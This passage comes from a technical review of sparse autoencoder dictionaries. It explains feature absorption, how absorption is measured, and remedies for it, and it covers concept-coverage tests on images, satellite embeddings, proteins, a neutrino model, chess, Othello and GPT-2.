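| Specific latent | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1$ |

On an S word other than "short", the input is $\mathbf{f}_1$. The general latent fires with strength 1, the specific one stays silent, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", the input is $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. The general latent now fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one with strength 1, which gives

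$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2.$$

This is also exact for any value of $\delta$. An input of $\mathbf{f}_2$ alone would reveal the problem, because the dictionary would add an S that wasn't there, but no such input exists.

Reconstruction therefore does not care about $\delta$, and sparsity decides. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an S word other than "short" and $p_{11}$ the probability of "short", the expected L1 penalty is

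$$p_{10} + p_{11}\,(2-\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is completely silent on "short". Suppose that a quarter of inputs contain the general feature and a fifth of those contain the specific one as well. Then $p_{10}$ is 0.20 and $p_{11}$ is 0.05, and full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, but dictionaries commonly keep every direction at length 1. Under that constraint, the specific latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. As $\delta$ rises, the penalty on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

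Trained toy dictionaries behaved as the argument predicts. When Chanin and colleagues let all the features in their four-latent experiment occur independently, the absorption disappeared and the dictionary recovered every feature perfectly. With dependent features, absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty. Absorption still helps such a dictionary because, when one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the dictionary can use the other for something else.

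Absorption can also be partial. A latent that merges the specific and general features fixes the ratio between them, so if the general feature varies in strength, the general latent has to fire a little to correct the total. In one run it fired at 0.22 alongside the specific feature, compared with 1.00 on its own, and it stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption can therefore occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one, but it is weaker. These toy models are tiny, and larger synthetic hierarchies give a harder test.

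### Counting the absorbed words

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first find a letter's main latents with their test for splitting (a gain in F1 of more than 0.03 per added latent), so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption. Then they look for held-out words that meet all of these conditions:

1. The probe on the full activation identifies the letter correctly.
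2. None of the letter's main latents fires.
3. The latent with the largest effect on the model's spelling has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
4. That latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they expect that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

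The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot from letter to letter. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because it relies on ablation.

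Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure for their benchmark so that it works at every layer. Instead of switching latents off, they calculate how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies. Let $c_{\text{main}}$ be the main latents' total contribution along the probe and $c_{\text{abs}}$ the total from absorbing latents. If the probe identifies the letter and the main latents supply less of it than the activation contains, the word's score is

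$$\frac{c_{\text{abs}}}{c_{\text{abs}} + c_{\text{main}}}.$$

Other words that the probe gets right score zero, and the benchmark averages over all of them. Suppose the activation extends 10 units along the S probe, with the main latents contributing 2 and absorbing latents 6. The score is then 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75. The original measure would not have counted this word because a main latent fired.

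The gain in sensitivity makes small scores harder to interpret. A first version of the benchmark required an absorbing latent to have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the activation's extent along it. The final version sets these thresholds so low that any latent with a positive contribution counts. If the main latents supply 9 units out of 10, and dozens of unrelated latents that overlap slightly with S supply the last one, the score is 0.1. Superposition makes such overlaps unavoidable, so a small score is weak evidence of absorption, and comparisons between dictionaries are more meaningful than the absolute numbers. The benchmark's charts show one minus the score, so higher is better.

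### When a low rate is bad news

The benchmark's history shows that a low absorption rate can easily be misleading. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which researchers had adopted for their better reconstruction, had much more absorption than the older ReLU design. They reversed this finding in March 2025, after they improved their training of ReLU dictionaries and found that the retrained ones had the most absorption of any design. They now believe that the original ReLU dictionaries scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

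This fits how absorption works, since a dead latent cannot absorb anything. If no live latent represents "short", the general latent has to fire on the word, or the dictionary fails to represent its first letter. Training time may also have skewed the first comparison, because absorption increases with training and the JumpReLU dictionaries, from Gemma Scope, had trained for much longer than the others.

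Zhang and colleagues found another way a dictionary can get a low absorption rate. In their ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, a letter's main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of its words, even though the rules allowed up to 11 main latents per letter. No other latent absorbed the misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries have no latent for the letter. Absorption rates alone would make these dictionaries look excellent, so the rate needs to be reported with recall.

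Whether such a dictionary "covers" a letter depends on the F1 threshold. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, counts a letter as represented if F1 is above 0.4. A latent that fires only on words starting with the letter passes if it fires on just over a quarter of them. With a threshold of 0.8, it would have to fire on over two thirds. The same dictionary could therefore cover most of the alphabet at 0.4 but hardly any of it at 0.8.

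### Attempts to reduce absorption

Judging by the Gemma Scope results, a smaller or less sparse dictionary should have less absorption. But a smaller dictionary will have fewer latents for rare concepts, and a less sparse one will have more active latents to read on every token. Chanin and colleagues doubt that tuning size and sparsity can solve the problem, and most remedies instead change how the dictionary is trained.

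In the benchmark, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and L0 in the usual range. They were also the only design in which absorption hardly grew with dictionary size. However, their reconstruction was somewhat poorer than that of TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries at the same sparsity.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds a training step that disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text, because these patterns encourage absorption. It reports consistently lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, along with better scores on other measures.

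*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) makes a more radical change by dividing the dictionary's latents into groups that switch on and off together. The main experiment, on GPT-2 small, used 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active on each token. Once a group is on, using another of its directions does not use up another of the 20 slots. If one group holds both a general concept and a specific case of it, training does not favor dropping the general one.

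They compared this design with three others, all with 24,576 latents and trained on the same 300 million tokens of text. The table gives each design's average first-letter absorption score as a percentage. They score absorption much as the benchmark does but keep stricter thresholds: at most three latents may share the absorption, and together they must supply at least 40% of the letter.

| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
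|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 |

At an L0 of 120, the subspace-aware dictionary has about half the absorption of its nearest rival. On 8.7% of words, its main latents did not activate at all and another latent supplied the letter, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK. But BatchTopK did better at an L0 of 60, and with twice as many latents, TopK and BatchTopK both did better at 60 and 120. A group of six has room for only a few S words, which may be why the letter test doesn't show the design at its best. The comparison is also not perfectly even, because Dalili and Mahdavi normalised the inputs and warmed up the learning rate only for their own design.

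The subspace-aware method had drawbacks here too. Its reconstruction preserved 98.7% of the model's ability to predict text, against 99.6 or 99.7% for the others, on a scale where deleting the activation scores 0% and leaving it alone scores 100%. Written explanations also predicted a group's activity less accurately than a single latent's (83.2%, compared with 86.3 to 88.4%), perhaps because one description has to cover several related things.

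The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Matryoshka dictionaries, the best in the benchmark, are the worst here at every L0. Absorption also rises with L0, whereas Chanin and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all found more absorption in sparser dictionaries. The choice of model may partly explain this, since very small models such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M may represent spelling less robustly. The scoring rules also differ. Until someone separates these causes, a ranking of designs by absorption on one model should probably not be applied to another.

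### From letters to weekdays and animals

Dalili and Mahdavi also took the test beyond spelling. They chose ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each has between 4 and 16 members, which they found in ordinary text. The family plays the part of the letter and the member the part of the word, so a "weekday" latent that stays silent on "Wednesday" while a "Wednesday" latent fires is a case of absorption. These are the average scores for the same dictionaries:

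| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Subspace-aware | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

Every ordinary design scored worse on families than on letters, so absorption is not specific to spelling. The figures are rough, though, as TopK's 52.7 has a standard deviation of 18 over three seeds.

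The subspace-aware design leads throughout, but it benefits from the test counting a whole group as one unit, since a group has six directions and an ordinary latent has one. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the groups from six latents to two, the score at an L0 of 120 rose from 23.9 to 43.4, close to Matryoshka's 46.4. Someone who wants a single latent per concept would gain little from the design. But a group can both detect a family of concepts and show which member is present. A simple classifier identified the member 86.2% of the time using the group that best detected the family, compared with 68.9% using up to six BatchTopK latents. In a similar dictionary for Mistral-7B, the months formed a ring in calendar order within one group.

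Unlike the letter test, the family test might report absorption where there is none. A probe for "animal" might add up separate directions for dogs, horses and so on, even if the model has no general direction for animals that could be absorbed. For "short", the second ablation showed that the model used the S direction. The evidence for families is weaker. In Mistral-7B, removing the weekday group's directions at "Monday" cut the probability that the model would later complete a repeated sentence with the name of a weekday from 90.0% to 45.2%. That suggests the model uses the information in this group, but it doesn't show whether the model has a general "weekday" direction or only directions for particular days.

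Letters are also unusual because a word like "short" always starts with the same one. A large dictionary has latents for many individual words, and each can absorb its word's first letter. Few words guarantee that a text is sarcastic or deceptive, so for concepts like these the toy experiments suggest that partial absorption would be more common, with the general latent firing weakly instead of not at all. A test that counts any firing might miss this.

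The first-letter test may understate how often a letter latent misses words in running text, because it counts each word in the vocabulary once. If common words get their own latents first, as other common concepts do, those latents are also the most likely to absorb the words' first letters. A letter latent that misses 5% of the vocabulary could then miss a much larger share of the words on a page.

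By the same reasoning, a deception latent might miss familiar cases, such as phishing, because those are the most likely to have their own latents.

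## What do annotated images, maps and proteins show?

The alphabet is a convenient but short list of concepts. Experts in other fields have drawn up much longer ones, such as the plumage patterns in a bird guide, the land-cover classes on a map, and the sites and domains that biologists have catalogued in proteins. People have labelled large collections of photographs, satellite images and protein sequences with these terms, often marking exactly where each one applies. Researchers can train sparse dictionaries on networks that process such data, as they do on language models, and then measure coverage of hundreds of concepts without writing a new list.

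Counting concepts in this way is older than sparse dictionaries. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared single units of image-recognition networks with images labelled pixel by pixel, and counted how many distinct concepts at least one unit detected. Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to this count. Klotz and colleagues follow this work in defining interpretability as agreement with human-labelled concepts, and apply the definition to sparse dictionaries.

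### Matching latents to birds and everyday objects

Their first list comes from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes for the colour, shape and pattern of body parts, such as "breast pattern: striped". The second is the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They ran the photographs through two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, took one activation per photograph, and trained four dictionary designs with 128 to 4,096 latents. Most of the dictionaries had about 32 active latents per photograph, which is also the average number of attributes labelled on a bird.

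For each attribute, they recorded the F1 of the best single latent and of a small group. An algorithm they call fully-binary matching pursuit builds the group:

1. Mark every photograph that has the attribute as unexplained.
2. Find the latent whose firings best match the unexplained photographs.
3. Add it to the group, which counts as firing if any member fires, and cross off the photographs it explains.
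4. If the group's F1 on all the labels has not improved, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the group reaches its size limit.

Step 2 can use F1, but it works better with a variant that gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

Precision matters more because the algorithm joins latents with "or", so a later latent can add photographs that an earlier one missed but can't remove its false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a striped breast. Latents B and C fire on different striped birds, and latent A misses five of B's birds and five of C's.

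| Latent | Striped birds found | False alarms | F1 | F with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If step 2 uses F1, the algorithm starts with A, and the group reaches only 0.77 after B and C are added because A's 60 false alarms remain. With β at 0.5, the algorithm starts with B and adds C, which brings the group to 0.97, and then rejects A.

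When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They suspect that a dictionary has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Scores hardly improved beyond three latents, so they set the default limit at three.

A bigger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, so they also score an untrained dictionary of the same size with the same rule and subtract its result:

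$$\Delta\text{match} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\Big[F_1^{\text{trained}}(a) - F_1^{\text{untrained}}(a)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the number of attributes. On this measure, groups built by the algorithm consistently beat single latents. Simply joining the latents with the best individual scores does not work. For a Matryoshka dictionary with 256 latents on COCO, ten latents chosen that way scored 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the algorithm's group.

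Scores were higher for COCO's objects than for the bird attributes, probably because objects such as giraffes and umbrellas differ more than two kinds of breast pattern do. On the birds, every design scored well below logistic regression probes trained on the same activations, so the activations carry attribute information that no small group of latents captures.

### Editing one thing in a photograph

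To catch latents that track only a concept's usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs with an image generator. They made 2,933 pairs of birds in which one attribute replaces another, such as a spotted breast for a solid one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the generator removed every instance of one object. Let $g$ be 1 if the group matched to an attribute fires and 0 if it does not. The score for one pair of birds is

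$$\big(g_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}} - g_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}}\big) - \big(g_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}} - g_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}\big),$$

and they average it over all pairs. If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, the pair scores 2. For scenes, only the second bracket applies and the maximum is 1. Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero.

The edited pictures are imperfect. People checked every scene pair that an automatic classifier had passed and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object remained. For the birds, a blind recheck suggests that about 10% of the pairs the classifier passed are flawed, so even a perfect group could not reach the maximum.

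Klotz and colleagues also checked whether groups matched to unedited attributes stayed the same. On average, 12% of these groups changed state in the scenes and 21% in the birds. They regard this as low, but it means that when one bird attribute was edited, the dictionary showed about one in five unrelated attributes appearing or disappearing. Flawed edits may account for some of these changes.

### When better matches fail the edit test

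The two scores often moved differently as dictionaries grew. These are the trends for CLIP with groups of up to three latents:

| Design | Birds: matching score | Birds: edit score | Scenes: edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 latents | Follows the matching score | Falls after about 512 to 1,024 latents |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Rises until 2,048, but low overall |
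| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then drops sharply | Falls after about 512 to 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Fluctuates around a stable level | Falls only at 4,096 |

The matching score for scenes rose with dictionary size in every design, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Someone using only the matching score would therefore choose a large dictionary, even where a smaller one does better on the edit test. Across all the dictionaries, matching and edit scores were positively correlated on the birds. On the scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents.

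Individual cases suggest how matches can fail. In a TopK dictionary with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four pictures related to tennis, one of which showed no ball. This latent would probably still fire on a tennis scene if the ball were removed. A group matched to orange upperparts responded to birds with orange underparts, so it had detected the colour but not its position. For purple underparts, which few birds in the collection have, none of the four pictures with the strongest activations showed the attribute. This fits the finding that the chemical elements and cities without latents were the rare ones.

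Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but it is uncertain how widely this advice applies. On the birds, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also reconstructed unseen photographs less well as they grew, so their scores may have peaked early because there were too few training photographs. A lack of training data does not explain the COCO results, where reconstruction kept improving while the edit scores fell. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and its Matryoshka dictionaries did best on the bird edits at the largest sizes. Even a dictionary of 4,096 latents is small compared with those for large language models.

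### Latents with holes in them

Some image collections label every pixel, so researchers can test whether a latent covers a whole object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, did this with ADE20K, a set of scenes divided into labelled regions. DINOv2 cuts each picture into small square patches and computes an activation for each. A latent for grass should fire on every patch of a lawn, but in ordinary dictionaries it often misses some of them, and neighbouring patches activate different latents.

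They attribute this partly to the loss, which adds up errors patch by patch. Shuffling a picture's patches would leave the total unchanged, so training does not favour a latent that covers a connected region over one that covers scattered pieces. Yet nearby patches are related, since a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same picture do.

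Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part $\mathbf{s}_i$, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part $\mathbf{r}_i$, which accounts for what remains, such as edges and small objects. For every pair of neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$, training adds a penalty based on

$$\|\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j\|^2,$$

together with a limit on the size of the local part. The penalty is low when the smooth parts agree and the local parts differ.

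Mencattini and colleagues measure coverage by finding the best latent for each labelled class and dividing its F1 by that of a linear probe. An ordinary TopK dictionary averaged 57.5% of the probe's score, and the spatial version averaged 65.4%. Spatial versions of the other three designs they tried also scored higher. On synthetic pictures with known concepts, the spatial version identified more accurately where concepts were present in all 300 comparisons for TopK and BatchTopK, and in 85% of those for ReLU.

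The gain on real pictures may come from the spatial encoder's use of neighbouring patches rather than from better directions in the dictionary. Knowing that a patch is surrounded by grass helps to identify it as grass, and an ordinary encoder lacks that information. The spatial version also reconstructed activations less well, especially their fine detail. Its explained variance was lower by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the picture and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. This would matter little for a concept list of only lawns and ceilings, but it might matter more for a list of small objects.

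### When raw activations cover more than the dictionary

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) tested coverage on maps. An Earth embedding summarises a year of satellite observations of one small square of land as a list of numbers. The paper used two public sets of embeddings with 10-metre squares, AlphaEarth (64 numbers per square) and Tessera (128). Its dictionaries had 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active on each square.

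The concepts came from 14 existing maps of land cover, land use, roads, landforms, soils and similar things. On AlphaEarth, 159 classes occurred often enough to be scored. The rule is to count the classes that at least one unit can detect:

$$\text{UCov}_\tau = \Big|\Big\{c : \max_j \text{AUROC}^{\pm}(z_j;c) \ge \tau\Big\}\Big|, \qquad \text{AUROC}^{\pm} = \max(A,\,1-A).$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary AUROC of unit $j$ on class $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Folding the AUROC this way also credits a unit that marks a class by taking low values on it. Dividing the count by 159 gives coverage as a share.

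| Units | Classes covered at 0.60 | Share of 159 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 153 | 96% | 143 |
| Raw embedding | 151 | 95% | 147 |
| Matryoshka dictionary | 146 | 92% | 126 |
| BatchTopK dictionary | 140 | 88% | 116 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 129 | 81% | 110 |
| Random directions, no training | 120 | 75% | 88 |
| ReLU dictionary | 111 | 70% | 87 |

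The raw embedding covers more classes with its 64 numbers than any sparse dictionary does with 1,024 latents. The same happened on Tessera, where the raw embedding covered 133 classes at 0.60 and the dictionaries covered between 74 and 117.

This is possible because one unit can count for several classes. For example, a raw number that is high in wet places and low in dry ones would tell forest, wetland and rice fields from other land somewhat better than chance. It would do the same for deserts, since low values also count, so this one number could cover four classes. Benson and colleagues sorted the map classes into 20 broader groups, such as water and cropland, and found that a typical raw number reached an AUROC of 0.65 for 12 of them. Of the 672 Matryoshka latents that could separate any class better than chance, 88% reached that AUROC for at most one group, and most of those reached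 it for none.

Sparse latents also find it harder to pass. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of the squares in a class and a share $q$ of the others. If we consider only whether it fires,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q).$$

To reach 0.60, a latent has to fire on at least 20% of the class. With 16 of 1,024 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all squares. A latent that perfectly identifies one kind of forest will fail the test for "forest" if that kind makes up less than 20% of the forest squares.

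Benson and colleagues found one latent that was active mainly on woody vegetation in tropical rainforest climates, another in hot semi-arid climates and a third in cold northern ones. An ecologist might find these more useful than one latent for trees. But they could also be latents for regions of the world, because dividing forests at random into compact areas of the same size gave about the same agreement with climate and vegetation maps.

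With 16 active latents, BatchTopK explained 97% of the variance of AlphaEarth, so the result does not mean that the dictionaries discarded the map classes. The comparison does show that finding at least one rough detector for nearly every class did not require decomposing the embedding. The case for the dictionary would therefore depend on its detectors being more specific. But when the directions were random and only the encoder was trained, 89% of the latents matched at most one group, about the same as for Matryoshka. This kind of specificity therefore comes from sparsity. The evidence that learning the directions improves coverage is a lead of 11 classes for BatchTopK (140 to 129), from a single training run of each.

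A different counting rule would reverse the order. If each unit could count only towards its best class, the raw embedding could cover at most 64 classes because it has only 64 numbers. Benson and colleagues reject this rule because it would give the dictionaries an advantage that disappears when every representation is treated the same way. The rule is closer to the idea of a dedicated latent, but it favours representations with many units, whether or not those units are good.

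The 159 classes also include repeated concepts. Several maps have their own class for water or forest, so a dictionary with a good water detector scores several points higher than one without. The maps disagree with one another and come from different years, which is why Benson and colleagues use such low thresholds.

### Protein annotations

Protein language models process a protein as a string of amino acids, much as other language models process text. Swiss-Prot, a database maintained by experts, records which stretches of a protein form a known domain, bind a metal or have some other function. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) established the usual way of testing dictionaries against these annotations. For each concept, it picks the latent with the highest F1 on one set of proteins and scores that latent on another. An F1 above 0.5 counts as a match.

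By this measure, latents matched the annotations better than the raw units of ESM-2, the protein model under study, which is the opposite of the result for satellite maps. The measure may partly explain the difference, because F1 counts every false alarm, and a raw unit that responds a little to many things produces many false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues also found that latents beat raw units on text, using accuracy instead of F1, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

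A later study, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), applied the method to 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and about 31 million amino acids. It compared ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 20,480 latents, with 100 active at a time.

| Model and design | Concepts covered | Share of 476 | Matching pairs of latent and concept |
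|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Matryoshka | 233 | 48.9% | 2,677 |
| 3 billion, TopK | 233 | 48.9% | 2,461 |
| 8 million, Matryoshka | 72 | 15.1% | 287 |
| 8 million, TopK | 95 | 20.0% | 844 |

Model size mattered far more than dictionary design. With the larger model, F1 rose by an average of 0.25 on more than 400 of the concepts, and coverage of protein domains reached 76%, compared with 20 to 28% for the smaller model. The dictionaries were the same size, so many of the concepts missing from the smaller model's dictionaries were probably absent from its activations or only faintly present. Training a probe for each concept on both models would help to show how far a low coverage, such as 15%, is due to the model, the dictionary or both.

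The last column makes coverage look much better than the second does. The larger model's Matryoshka dictionary has more than 11 matching latents per covered concept, but over half of the listed concepts have no matching latent. *InterPLM* also reports how many latents match some concept at each layer, and that number can grow even when the dictionary covers no new concepts.

For domains, the scoring rule is lenient about recall because it counts how many domains a latent fires in, not how many of their amino acids it fires on. A latent that fires on a single amino acid in each domain of a given type, and nowhere else, gets a perfect F1. If the domains were 100 amino acids long and recall counted every amino acid, its F1 would be 0.02. The lenient rule makes sense for a biologist who wants to know which proteins contain the domain, but someone who needs the domain's boundaries would have to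 count amino acids.

### Concepts a model holds but does not use

Concepts in physics can be defined exactly. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. One of their concepts is a "bright-clean" event, in which the total recorded charge exceeds a set value and less than 5% of the pulses are of a less reliable kind. They looked for latents on one set of events and tested them on another, controlling for related quantities and using dictionaries trained from four seeds.

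Latents for signal quality, brightness and geometry passed these tests, but removing or overwriting them had almost no effect on the model's estimate of the direction. Poor reconstruction cannot explain this, because running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction moved the estimate by only 0.65 degrees on average.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be. This output, unlike the first, depended on the latents for quality and brightness. A criterion based on the model's behaviour would therefore mark these concepts as missing when applied to the first output but as present when applied to the second.

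## How much is recovered when the full list of concepts is known?

When a dictionary for an ordinary language model has no latent for a listed concept, the dictionary may have failed to recover it, the model may never have learned it, or the labels may be wrong. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by working where they know what there is to find. One option is a model trained on a board game, where the moves so far determine the position of every piece. Another is to make artificial activations, without a model, by adding up invented feature directions. With artificial activations, the researcher knows every feature and which examples contain it, so any feature without a latent is one the dictionary failed to recover.

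### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 dictionaries for each of two small language models, one that predicts the next move in chess and one that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Both models have activations of 512 numbers, and their only input is a list of moves. Even so, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

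The main list for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "a white knight on f3". The Othello list has 128 entries, one for each of the two colours of disc on each of the 64 squares. A second chess list covers properties that matter for choosing a move. It has a dozen single conditions, such as check or a pin, and two entries for every square, for whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player may move there.

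The chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares, because the length of the game so far is enough to guess most of them. Including these pieces raised the score of a dictionary for the model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer holds very little information about the board.

Their version of coverage is an average of F1 scores, not the share of concepts that pass a threshold:

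$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{j,\,t}\;F_1(\phi_{j,t};\,g)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list, and $\phi_{j,t}$ is 1 when latent $j$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value. The best $t$ is usually 0.2 or less.

A second measure, board reconstruction, combines latents. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any of its latents fires, and compute the F1 of the whole predicted board. This is the "or" rule for groups, with no limit on group size but with high precision required of each latent.

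| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best dictionary | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The probes are nearly perfect, so the activations contain almost the whole board, and the gap in coverage comes from the dictionaries. Most of the information is still in the latents, but it is divided up differently from the list of concepts. Many latents represent a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a latent is active, both pieces are reliably present, but it misses the many positions that have only one of them.

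Sparsity also works against having a latent for each piece. In an Othello position with 40 discs, 40 entries on the list are true at once, so a dictionary with one latent per entry would need at least 40 active latents. A single token of ordinary text may involve fewer of the concepts on a typical list, in which case results from the games would understate coverage in a language model. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a separate breakdown by concept gives lower scores for the chess pieces (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction).

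The same breakdown shows how misleading a high F1 can be. These are some of the scores for the second chess list:

| Property | Probe | Best latent | Best latent, model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
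| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The latent for check clearly reflects something the model learned. The score of 0.96 for having a queen is much weaker evidence, since a dictionary for an untrained model does almost as well. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a latent that tracks the move number would predict fairly well whether a player still has one. The scores for "can give check" may be even weaker evidence. If a player could give check in 35% of positions, a latent that fired on every position would get an F1 of 0.52. The probes also do poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent them along single directions, or at all.

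Even in a game, measured coverage depends on how the listed concepts are worded. The models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" more than as white and black, and one latent fired for a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it was. Karvonen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only activations from just before White's move. Without that restriction, a researcher who listed pieces by color would have found latents that each seemed to cover half of two concepts.

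The tests were useful for comparing dictionaries. Those with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, even though they scored the same on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. The two networks learned their activations through training, so these activations are more like a language model's than artificial data would be. But the networks' world is much smaller than a language model's, and the list of concepts is complete only for the positions of the pieces, because nobody knows what else the networks represent about a game.

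### One grammatical task in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) applied the idea to ordinary words, using a task that earlier researchers had studied in detail. GPT-2 small has to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model does this by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. Three attributes therefore describe a prompt: the name that should come next (the indirect object), the repeated name (the subject), and which of the two comes first.

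From these labels they computed a dictionary directly, without training an autoencoder. The direction for value $v$ of an attribute $a$ is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{a=v} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid a=v) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

Adding a prompt's three directions to the overall average approximates the prompt's activation. Plain averages are enough here because the attributes are independent. If Mary usually came first in the sentence, the average for "Mary" would also contain part of the direction for that word order. For the general case, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions together by least squares, and *SAGE* (2024), a later method for evaluating large dictionaries, does so.

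To replace one name with another inside the model, the experiment subtracts the first name's direction and adds the second's. More than 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as it did when the real activation from the changed prompt was inserted. This makes the supervised dictionary a stronger reference than a probe, because it shows that the model uses these directions.

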